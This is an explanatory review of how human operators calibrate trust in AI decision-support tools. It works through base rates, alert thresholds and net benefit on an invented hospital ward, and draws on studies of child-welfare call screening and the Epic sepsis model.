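# How operators judge the reliability of AI decision-support tools: the information sources, how the evidence is produced, and how it is carried forward

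## What an operator has to judge when an AI tool gives advice

A decision-support tool gives an alert, a score, a forecast or a recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. Nurses, radiologists, weather forecasters, pilots, emergency dispatchers and security analysts work with such tools. The operator is the person who receives the advice during live work and decides what to do with it.

When an alert appears, the operator can follow it, check it against something else first, or override it. Some alerts will be wrong, and the operator usually cannot tell at that moment whether this is one of them. The operator therefore has to judge how likely the alert is to be right and whether that is likely enough to act on.

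People rely on automation too much in some cases and too little in others. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, gives examples of both. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

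### Trust, reliance and reliability

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and could leave them worse off. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) report in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that this is the most common definition in research on trust in AI. Reliance is the operator's behaviour in response to the advice. Reliability is how often the tool is right on a stated kind of case under stated conditions.

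An operator's reliance on a tool depends on more than trust. Lee and See place trust in a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, with other factors intervening along the way. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to use it, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may also have to rely on a system they trust little. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

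Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the tool's reliability. Lee and See draw it as a graph of trust against capability. On the diagonal the two match; above it lies overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and below it distrust, which can lead to disuse. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for measuring calibration while a system runs, turns the graph into a subtraction:

Δ = H − M

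Here H is an estimate of the person's trust and M an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. Trust counts as well calibrated if H and M differ by no more than a tolerance τ, as over-trust if H is higher by more than τ, and as under-trust if H is lower by more than τ. The tolerance is a design choice, and a smaller one suits riskier work. Subtracting M from H assumes that an attitude and a hit rate fit on one scale, which is a strong assumption. It also misses a condition that *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) draws from the older literature on automation, that trust is calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts every machine to the same degree will match a few of them by luck, and the subtraction would still count that trust as well calibrated.

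Lee and See's notion of resolution, which is how far trust changes when reliability changes, helps to show when trust matches reliability only by luck. A nurse who trusts a tool that is right on one alert in ten as much as a tool that is right on nine in ten has poor resolution, even if one of the two happens to deserve exactly that much trust. Specificity concerns what the trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, an operator trusts each function or mode of a system according to how well it performs. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the tool's reliability from moment to moment as the situation changes, instead of reflecting only the long-run average.

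An operator can therefore have the right amount of trust on average and still trust the wrong alerts. A single questionnaire rating will not detect this. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much empirical work still measures trust with one overall self-report, although calibration concerns how well trust matches what the tool can do under the conditions its users meet.

Score calibration, despite its similar name, concerns the confidence score that many tools attach to an output, which is the tool's estimate of the probability that the output is correct. A tool has good score calibration if its scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of the outputs it gives 80% confidence are correct. Many tools are poorly calibrated in this sense. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier work in which high-confidence predictions from modern neural networks were often wrong.

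Score calibration is a property of the tool, while trust calibration also depends on the operator, so either can exist without the other. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports an experiment on how people interpret an AI's stated confidence. According to a cognitive model fitted to their choices, participants at first assumed the AI was about 65% accurate when it reported 50% confidence, so even a perfectly calibrated score would have misled them. With practice, their interpretation came to match the AI's actual accuracy closely. This happened even when the stated confidence was too high or too low, so participants in those conditions developed well-calibrated trust despite the badly calibrated score.

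### Four outcomes

Advice is right or wrong, and the operator follows it or does not. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, use these names for the combinations:

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator follows** | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) |
| **Operator does not follow** | Detrimental overriding (under-reliance) | Corrective overriding |

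Checking the advice has no cell of its own because it only postpones the choice, and the operator still ends up in one of the four cells afterward.

The table shows why counting how often people follow advice is a poor way to assess their reliance on it. A nurse who obeys every alert follows the wrong ones as well as the right ones. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* observes that studies have nonetheless used this count to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance. The table also leaves out what the operator had decided before the advice arrived. An operator who had already reached the same conclusion alone has not relied on the tool by agreeing with it, so some formal measures of reliance, such as the one in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), also record that earlier decision.

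### An invented ward

Suppose that a hospital ward receives 1,000 patients a month and that 5% of them, 50 people, deteriorate: they become so ill that they need intensive care, or they die. A tool monitors their records and alerts the nurse when it classes a patient as high-risk. It catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. All these figures are invented, and a month on the ward then looks like this:

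| | Patient deteriorates | Patient does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| **Silence** | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The absence of an alert is also advice. A nurse who leaves a patient alone because no alert has come is following the tool, and in ten cases a month this is over-reliance.

How far the nurse should trust the tool depends on whether it has raised an alert. The tool is right for 895 patients in 1,000, an accuracy of 89.5%. Its alerts are right in 40 of 135 cases, or 29.6% (the positive predictive value), and its silences are right in 855 of 865, or 98.8%. A nurse responding to an alert needs the 29.6%. If she uses the 89.5% instead, she overestimates the alert's chance of being right about threefold. If she concludes from a run of false alarms that the tool is mostly wrong, she misjudges its silences, which make up most of its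 output. The 80% catch rate matters most to whoever decides whether the ward can safely cut back its routine rounds. Accuracy is perhaps the least useful figure, since a tool that never raised an alert would be right for 95% of these patients and help none of them. These percentages hold only for this ward, and the same tool's alerts would be right less often where fewer patients deteriorate.

Real tools produce figures of this order. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six early warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays, 4.6% of which ended in death on the ward or transfer from it to intensive care. At its high-risk threshold, a machine-learning score named eCART flagged 12.9% of stays and caught 76.1% of the deteriorations. Calculated from the paper's counts, about 27% of the flagged stays were true alarms, and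 the score flagged about 10% of the patients who did not deteriorate. The lead author is also affiliated with a company, AgileMD, so the ranking of the six scores calls for more caution than the counts do.

Even here, the share of correct alerts depends on what one counts. A patient's score changes many times during a stay. When Edelson and colleagues counted single readings and checked whether deterioration followed within 24 hours, the share at the same threshold was 23.3%. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, a separate evaluation of the same score, reported 14.2% in its retrospective data.

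### When an alert is worth acting on

An alert that is wrong seven times in ten sounds like one to ignore. Whether it is depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is right. If the nurse acts, she risks a needless action, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a needless action. If she does not, she risks a miss, with an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. Acting is the better choice when the expected cost of not acting is the larger, which rearranges to:

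*p* > cost of a needless action / (cost of a needless action + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless action, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, get the same threshold from the number of biopsies a doctor would accept. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a 10% threshold, and so implicitly treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

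On the invented ward, a patient with an alert has a 29.6% chance of deteriorating, well above the 10% threshold for acting, so the nurse should act. A patient without an alert has a 1.2% chance, well below the threshold. If a miss were only twice as harmful as a needless action, the threshold would rise to 33.3%, and the same alert would no longer justify acting by itself. It does so only when a miss is at least about 2.4 times as harmful. The tool is the same in all these cases. A nurse who follows a false alert has not necessarily chosen badly, even though the table of outcomes lists this as over-reliance. At a 10% threshold, catching 40 patients a month justifies accepting 95 false alarms.

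Vickers and colleagues combine true and false alerts into a measure they call net benefit. It is the number of true alerts minus the number of false alerts, with each false alert weighted by the odds at the threshold, here 1 to 9. For the ward this gives 40 − 95/9, or about 29, so acting on every alert is worth as much as using a tool that catches 29 deteriorating patients a month with no false alarms. Acting on all 1,000 patients gives 50 − 950/9, or about −56, which is worse than the net benefit of 0 from acting on nobody.

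The rule is simple, but the harms it weighs vary. A "miss" counts only for the harm that acting would have prevented, so a more effective treatment lowers the threshold for acting. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth giving once a patient's risk of a heart attack reaches 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Preferences also differ, so a doctor may set a lower threshold for a young parent who fears cancer than for an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures. The rule is also applied to each alert separately, but on a busy shift every response takes a nurse away from someone else, and a needless one does more harm when staff are short.

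Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat above the upper one. For an operator, these zones correspond roughly to overriding the tool's advice, checking it and following it. A check is worth making when its result could change what the operator does next. Repeating a set of vital signs takes a few minutes, so it makes sense even when the probability of serious illness is too low to justify calling out an emergency team.

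Errors in *p* therefore matter most near the threshold. At eCART's moderate-risk setting, 17.3% of flagged readings were right in the data of Edelson and colleagues (cut-off 94), and 9.0% were right in the separate evaluation (cut-off 93). An operator with a 10% threshold should act on such an alert if the first figure applies, but not if the second does. Poor score calibration causes similar errors. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a cancer model whose predictions are all divided by ten. The model would still rank patients in the same order, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and would decline a biopsy he should have.

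### The tool, the group and the case

The operator needs a value of *p* for the alert on the screen, and the available evidence may concern the tool as a whole, a group of cases, or this case. The ward tool's 89.5% accuracy describes the tool as a whole. The 29.6% figure describes a group, the patients the tool flags, and a hospital could narrow that group to, for example, flagged patients who have just had surgery. Evidence about this case could include the tool's confidence score for this patient or the nurse's discovery that a sensor has slipped off the patient's finger.

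*Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, by Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues, describes an experiment that illustrates the difference between a tool's overall accuracy and its accuracy on a group of cases. Sixteen people searched aerial images for a target with the help of an automated pointer that was right on 70% of trials. They could instead ask for a pointer that was always right but took five seconds to appear. The automated pointer failed when it had only one sensor to draw on or when its data were more than 24 hours old, and the screen displayed the number of sensors, the age of the data, or both. Participants who learned this pattern could use the fast pointer when the data were fresh and wait for the slower one when they were stale, whereas the 70% figure alone gave no reason to treat one trial differently from another. The participants mostly chose well,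 but when asked afterwards how often the automated pointer had been correct, they gave an average answer above 70%. People can therefore choose well between groups of cases while misjudging a tool's overall accuracy.

Evidence about an individual case can vary without indicating whether the AI's advice is correct, even though it seems like the best kind of evidence. Mishra and colleagues argue that operators need cues that vary from case to case to rely on AI appropriately, because if the output always looks the same, operators have no reason to follow it in one case and override it in another. In their experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the photograph-based and specification-based assessments agreed, although the experimenters had fixed the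 AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the two agreed.

A single case has no hit rate. A patient either deteriorates or doesn't, so a 30% chance of deterioration can only mean that about 30% of patients like her deteriorate. Evidence about one case is therefore mostly evidence about a very narrow group of similar cases, and the narrower the group, the fewer past cases support the figure. The hypothetical ward has 40 true alerts in a month. Across a dozen diagnoses, that averages three or four each, which is too few to tell whether a good record is due to luck.

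## The information sources operators draw on

A nurse who wants to know how often the ward tool's alerts are right can consult several sources, but most do not contain that figure. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, mention training, conversations with other users, and feedback on a tool's performance, and add that designers can put such information into the tool's interface. The table divides these sources into narrower categories.

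| Source | Who produces it | When it reaches the operator | What it describes | What makes it vary | How it typically misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and documentation | Developers, hospitals, outside evaluators | Before first use, if at all | The tool, sometimes case groups | The test cases, the alert threshold, the definition of a correct alert | Local cases differ from the test cases |
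| Training and first trials | Developers, trainers, the operator | Before first use and in the first weeks | The tool and case groups | The choice of examples, luck in the first few cases | A tidy demonstration or one early error passes for the long-run record |
| Signals shown with each recommendation | The tool and its designers | With the advice | The case | Input data, the model, wording and layout | A confident presentation passes for evidence that the advice is right |
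| The operator's own check | The operator, with other instruments, records and knowledge | Between advice and decision | The case | Time, skill, access to raw data | The check repeats the tool's own faulty input |
| Outcomes learned later | Later events and tests, and whoever follows them up | Hours to years afterwards | The case; over many cases, the group and the tool | Which cases anyone follows up | Misses stay invisible, and treatment can prevent the event that would have proved an alert right |
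| Aggregate monitoring | The organisation's data staff, the vendor | At intervals, if at all | The tool and case groups | The period, the mix of cases, the definitions | An average hides a weak group or a recent change |
| Colleagues and handovers | Other operators | At shift changes and in conversation | Any of the three | Who is talking and what they remember | One memorable failure can outweigh a long routine record |
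| Reputation, approval and management instructions | Vendors, regulators, professional bodies, managers | Before first use and throughout | The tool | Standards of approval, commercial and legal interests | Approval of the tool passes for evidence about this alert |

These sources can give very different impressions of the same tool. On the invented ward, a test report might give only the tool's 80% catch rate and the 10% rate at which it wrongly flags patients who do not deteriorate. The nurse cannot work out from these how often an alert is right unless she also knows how many patients deteriorate. Someone who counts alerts and outcomes across the whole ward can see directly that 29.6% of alerts are true. A nurse on duty for a fifth of the month's alerts sees 27, of which about 8 are true on average. By chance she could easily see 5 or 11 true alerts, which would suggest that 19% or 41%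 of alerts are true.

### Two ways of ordering the sources

Lee and See sort information about a machine into performance, process and purpose. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) summarises performance as what the automation does, process as how it operates, and purpose as why someone developed it. The three correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that make a person trustworthy in an older theory of trust. For the ward tool, the 29.6% is information about performance. Its use of oxygen readings from a finger sensor is information about process, and its makers' intention to flag anyone who might need intensive care is information about purpose.

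Of the three, only performance figures give a hit rate, but knowing a tool's process and purpose helps an operator predict where that rate will not hold. Dorton and Stanley (2023), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, describe a junior military user who nearly caused an unwarranted emergency. The user did not know that the AI was biased toward recommending the most dangerous threat it could not completely rule out, wherever it was operating. A tool with that purpose will raise many false alarms even when it works as intended, especially in quiet regions.

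Liao and Sundar call anything in a system that can contribute to a user's judgment of trust a trustworthiness cue, whether or not it has any bearing on how good the tool is. Cues come from the AI's output, from displays that help people understand the model (accuracy figures, explanations, documentation), and from the way people interact with the system, including its visual design. A person can examine what a cue means or apply a rule of thumb to it. These rules include accepting whatever an authority has approved, assuming that machines are more reliable than people, and assuming that a system able to explain itself must be capable. People tend to use them when they lack the knowledge, time or motivation to look closely. A nurse who examines the ward tool's 89.5% accuracy will ask how many patients deteriorate in the first place, rather than trust the figure because it is high.

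Liao and Sundar would keep rules of thumb, since nobody can examine everything and some of the rules usually hold. They recommend cues that the maker uses honestly, that reflect a real quality of the model, and that lead the intended users to a matching level of trust. Researchers can test the last property by changing the model's quality and seeing whether people's trust changes with it. Visual design would fail this test, although Liao and Sundar cite a survey of 2,500 people in which it was the feature respondents mentioned most often when judging websites. Their paper develops the theory and applies it to an imaginary symptom checker but contains no new experiment, so it suggests which rules people may apply to AI tools without measuring how often they do.

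The same source can fall into different categories in the two schemes. For example, a regulator's certificate may be based on careful performance tests, while the operator who sees it on the screen applies only the rule about authorities.

### What people consult in practice

In a report for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, Dorton and Stanley collected 67 incidents in which people gained or lost trust in an AI. Eight came from their own interviews with four people in national security, three in aviation and one in healthcare. Each interviewee chose a tool they strongly trusted or distrusted and described the event that had changed their mind. Another 29 incidents came from earlier publications that used nearly the same method, and 30 came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems harmed people. The collection leans toward failures,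 and they do not claim that it shows how common any kind of incident is.

Several of these users judged the tool by comparing its output with other evidence. In one military system, developers added an AI that smoothed the data and removed the raw signals from the display. Users protested because they had relied on faint signals to see what the AI was missing, and the developers put the raw data back. Analysts using a different tool changed one input to check that the tool was working correctly. Another user asked a separate intelligence team, which confirmed that a threat the AI had identified was in the area.

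A tool was harder to check when it was silent. One tool displayed nothing until it detected a particular kind of target, so its users thought it was broken. Once it had made a detection, they used it extensively, and one user said that quiet periods were less worrying because the indicators showed that the tool was running. The ward tool is silent for 865 of every 1,000 patients. Without such an indicator, a nurse cannot tell a patient the tool has assessed as low-risk from one whose data have stopped arriving.

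Users did not always need high accuracy to trust a tool. One user gained confidence in an algorithm because its results were consistently imperfect, which made its behaviour predictable. Intelligence analysts came to trust a tool with poor accuracy because it missed few real threats and searched more data than they could have read. Their trust fits the threshold rule, because they considered missing a threat far worse than checking a false alarm.

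In other incidents, trust depended on things that had little or nothing to do with how often the tool was right. One user would have trusted an AI more if its interface had been cleaner. Others trusted a tool because they could get a fault fixed by shouting across the hallway. A user who had been away from a tool for a long time assumed that its developers had improved it in the meantime, without having seen any evidence of it. A pilot of uncrewed aircraft was more cautious and wanted to reset trust after every software update, since experience with the old version might no longer apply.

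Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, asked airline and military pilots what they would want from a tool for diversions, which are unplanned landings at a different airport. They interviewed only three, with an average of 6,833 flying hours, and call their findings preliminary. In sessions of about two hours, each pilot described a difficult diversion and then commented on two mock-ups, using the example of a passenger having a heart attack. One mock-up listed nearby airports and marked values that needed attention, such as a storm on the route. The other ranked the airports by criteria the pilot had set.

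All three pilots wanted to know where the algorithm got its information, but none was interested in how it worked. One suggested linking the AI's output to documents that pilots already use, such as the briefing package. Two found the first mock-up more transparent because it summarised the problems at each airport, even though the summary did not explain the algorithm. In Lee and See's terms, the pilots wanted information about process, but only about the inputs.

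The pilots also wanted to know whether the tool was generally reliable before an emergency arose. One said that he would not use the system if he had to worry about what it had missed, because that would take more effort than making the decision himself. Another had experienced only four or five diversions in twelve years, too few to learn how reliable a tool was if he used it only for diversions, so he wanted to use it on ordinary flights as well. He also said that pilots always check things rather than trust them blindly, which explains why links to the original data mattered to him.

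*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) concerns security analysts, who sort large numbers of alerts about possible attacks. Participants, who were familiar with technical systems but were not all professional analysts, worked through a simulated stream of alerts with an AI that recommended a severity rating for each. They accepted assertively worded recommendations more often than hedged ones, even when the quality of the alerts was the same, and some cited the system's tone as a reason for agreeing. A run of confident recommendations also made them quicker to start accepting advice with little scrutiny.

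Malamas and Koutras also report that participants who received a misleading recommendation early on kept checking and overriding the tool after its accuracy had improved. Two problems weaken this evidence. Malamas and Koutras do not state how many people took part, and they describe all participants as having received the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some of them could have met an early error. The finding about wording does not depend on that comparison, but both findings come from a simulation in which mistakes had no real consequences.

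Before first use, an operator has no experience of the tool to draw on. To learn what medical experts want to know at that stage, Winter and Wilcox (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) found that introductory materials for a medical AI changed the strategies of pathologists who used it in a trial deployment.

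### Checking the tool against other evidence

Of the sources in the table, only the operator's own check can reveal an error in the current case when the tool shows no sign of one. Child-welfare call screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides unusually good evidence about such checks because a technical fault caused the tool to show staff wrong scores during real work.

Screeners in Allegheny County take calls from people such as teachers and relatives who suspect that a child is being neglected or abused. They must recommend whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). Since 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which calculates a score from administrative records. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool aims to estimate the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.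 The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. It displayed a score from 1 to 20, the highest that either prediction gave for any child in the case. If the removal score was 18 or more, screening out required a supervisor's approval.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries were wrongly returning zeros, so parts of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. Most scores were correct or nearly so, but some were far too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared both the displayed and the corrected scores with the staff's decisions. Their data covered 11,802 referrals in which the staff had a real choice.

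Staff decisions followed the recalculated scores more closely than the displayed scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. They screened in 66% of the cases that the tool labelled as mandatory, but 57% of those that had received the label by mistake. They compensated less well for scores that were too high, and the effect was clear only at the top of the scale.

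De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that, among the families investigated in the same 11-to-15 band, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15% of the others. This suggests that the staff had found families who needed help and had not merely reproduced the tool's intended output. The comparison covers only investigated families, so it cannot show how many families the staff wrongly chose not to investigate.

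Staff could have produced these results without noticing the fault. The tool displayed only a score, without its inputs, and a screener who read the family's records and gave the score limited weight would have produced much the same pattern. Among cases that should have received the mandatory label, staff screened in about the same share however low the displayed score was. Yet that share had risen overall, from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. If the displayed score had caused the whole increase, staff should have screened in fewer of the cases where the fault hid the risk. A retrospective study cannot resolve this. Some of the differences between the scores also arose because information about the adults in a case changed after the call, which an investigation could itself cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect that these changes affected the scores less than the zeros did.

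De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that two features of the work helped. Staff could still open the original records, which contained the correct history even when the tool's copy did not. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. An incident in Dorton and Stanley's collection gives reason for doubt. Senior intelligence analysts lost trust in an AI because their junior colleagues no longer learned to do the analysis by hand and could not recognise the AI's errors.

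The value of a check depends on how independent its errors are from the tool's. Suppose the nurse on the invented ward examines every flagged patient and is worried about 80% of those who will deteriorate and 20% of those who will not. She will then be worried about 32 of the 40 true alerts and 19 of the 95 false ones. If she is worried, the chance that the alert is right rises from 29.6% to 32/51, or 63%. If she is not, it falls to 8/84, or 9.5%, just below the 10% threshold for acting. This assumes her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. If she only rereads the faulty sensor that caused the alert, she will agree with the tool every time and the chance will remain 29.6%.

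In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours at the Allegheny County office observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors to see how they used the tool. The screeners took 32 calls while the researchers watched, but only seven led to a recommendation made with the tool, so much of the detail comes from what staff said about their work. Staff drew on case knowledge that the tool lacked and on their beliefs about how its abilities compared with their own. Organisational pressure also influenced them, as did the difference between what the tool predicts and what they were trying to decide.

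That last difference makes it hard to classify an override as right or wrong. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a research group's account of a related study, quotes a worker who thought that a ten-year-old prison term "has nothing to do with what's going on today." The prison term might still help predict a removal within two years. But the worker may have been judging whether the family needed an investigation now, and may have overridden a score that was accurate as a prediction.

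Another way to judge the staff's decisions is by their effect on racial disparities. GroupLens credits the workers with reducing the disparities in the tool's recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in disparities after the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse (2026) later found that its introduction reduced the gap between Black and White children in both screening decisions and removals from home. These findings can all hold to some extent, because GroupLens compares the workers with the tool alone, while the other two studies compare decisions before and after the tool's introduction. None of them shows how well a worker can recognise a wrong score in a particular case.

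### Reputation, approval and instructions

A hospital's decision to buy the ward tool, a regulator's approval and a respected colleague's recommendation can all be good reasons to start using it. But they concern the tool as a whole, so they cannot help the nurse tell the 40 true alerts from the 95 false ones. They are a useful guide to the tool overall only if the people behind them had evidence from cases like hers.

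Endorsements differ in how hard they are to fake. Liao and Sundar recommend that the industry favour cues that are expensive to produce, such as certification by an established review board or a good audit record, because a maker with a poor product will find them harder to supply. They acknowledge that this could put small companies at a disadvantage. The expense protects against deception, but it does not make a certificate more specific to the case the operator is judging.

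Approval can also change what operators do without changing what they believe about the advice. One pilot whom Storath and colleagues interviewed said that if something went wrong, he could show a court a screenshot from a certified system and say he had followed it. This protection makes following the tool safer for him personally. In the threshold rule, it changes the consequences he faces but not *p*, the chance that the advice is right. Storath and colleagues note that it might lead pilots to follow the AI when in doubt.

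Management instructions work in a similar way. Allegheny County's mandatory label gave staff information about a family's risk and also made it harder to screen the family out. The county introduced the score and the approval rule together, so the rise in investigations from 58% to 71% does not measure how much staff trusted the score. Staff still screened out about a third of labeled cases.

A manager's confidence in a figure may come from the tool. In one of Dorton and Stanley's incidents, experienced analysts treated an AI's output as a quick, rough estimate, but newer colleagues passed it up the chain of command as fact. The analysts needed a month or longer to work out the actual answer. By then their superiors had accepted the AI's number, and the analysts had to get the newer staff to tell their bosses it was wrong.

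## Evidence produced before a tool goes live

A developer usually produces the first evidence of a tool's reliability by testing it on past cases that were not used to train it. Researchers may then test the finished tool on patients from other hospitals, a step known as external validation. A hospital may also run a silent trial, in which the tool runs on the hospital's own live data but staff do not see the output. Operators receive the evidence as a document, a training session or a single figure such as "90% accurate", and information can be lost at every step before it reaches them.

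### The developer's test and a second ward

Testing a model on held-out cases shows whether what it learned applies beyond its training examples. These cases usually come from the same hospitals, years and equipment as the training data, so a good result does not show that the model will still work well when any of these change.

For risk scores, developers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Because AUROC does not depend on where a hospital sets the alert threshold, it is convenient for comparing models, but nurses cannot use it to tell how often an alert is right.

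How often an alert is right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of patients who have the condition. Suppose the hospital moves the ward tool to a second ward, where only 1% of patients deteriorate. It still catches 80% of those who do and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. For 1,000 patients on each ward, the results are:

| | First ward | Second ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 50 | 10 |
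| True alerts | 40 | 8 |
| False alerts | 95 | 99 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| Share of alerts that are right | 29.6% | 7.5% |
| Share of silences that are right | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | about 29 | −3 |

Accuracy has risen slightly, but only 8 of 107 alerts are now correct. That is 7.5%, below the 10% threshold for acting, so acting on an alert is no longer the right response. Net benefit is negative, so acting on every alert would do more harm than having no tool.

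This is because an alert is eight times as likely for a patient who will deteriorate as for one who will not (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of deterioration by eight. An alert raises the odds from 1:19 to 8:19 on the first ward, and from 1:99 to 8:99 on the second. The probability of deterioration after an alert reaches the 10% threshold only where at least one patient in 73, or about 1.4%, deteriorates.

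The alert may still justify a quick check on the second ward. If the nurse's own examination is as informative as before, and her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, the chance rises from 7.5% to about 24% when she is worried, which is high enough to act on. It falls to about 2% when she isn't. The hospital would therefore need to give the two wards different instructions for the same alert, but it couldn't tell this from the accuracy figure.

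### External validation and the Epic sepsis model

In practice, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate also change between hospitals. The best-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's documentation gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on data from three sites.

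Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and reported an AUROC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, and in many of these, clinicians had already started treatment before the alert. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

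Much of the gap arose because Epic and the University of Michigan team defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and timed its onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way can score well by predicting what clinicians have already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after clinicians had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong on its own definition, but he thought the definition was of little use to hospitals. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

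Later work supports Singh's explanation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a study by Kamran and colleagues, who found that the first version's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only predictions made before treatment. The model therefore failed in the period when a nurse wants a warning, before anyone has noticed the problem.

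Michigan's result was fairly typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the first version of the tool. In a single study of nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the average is a poor guide to performance at any particular hospital. Two of the evaluations in the review used the same alert threshold and found almost the same AUROC, 0.63 and 0.62, but 12% of alerts were right in the first and 8% in the second, where sepsis was less common.

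External tests sometimes confirm the developer's figures. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's deterioration index, which predicts much the same events as the invented ward tool, had an average AUROC of 0.79 in external tests, against 0.80 in Epic's own data. Epic's end-of-life index had an average of 0.76, against 0.89 in Epic's data. Because the gap varies, an operator cannot correct for optimism by subtracting a fixed amount from every developer's figure.

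Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can train or adjust it on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they chose the score at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

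| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% | AUROC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

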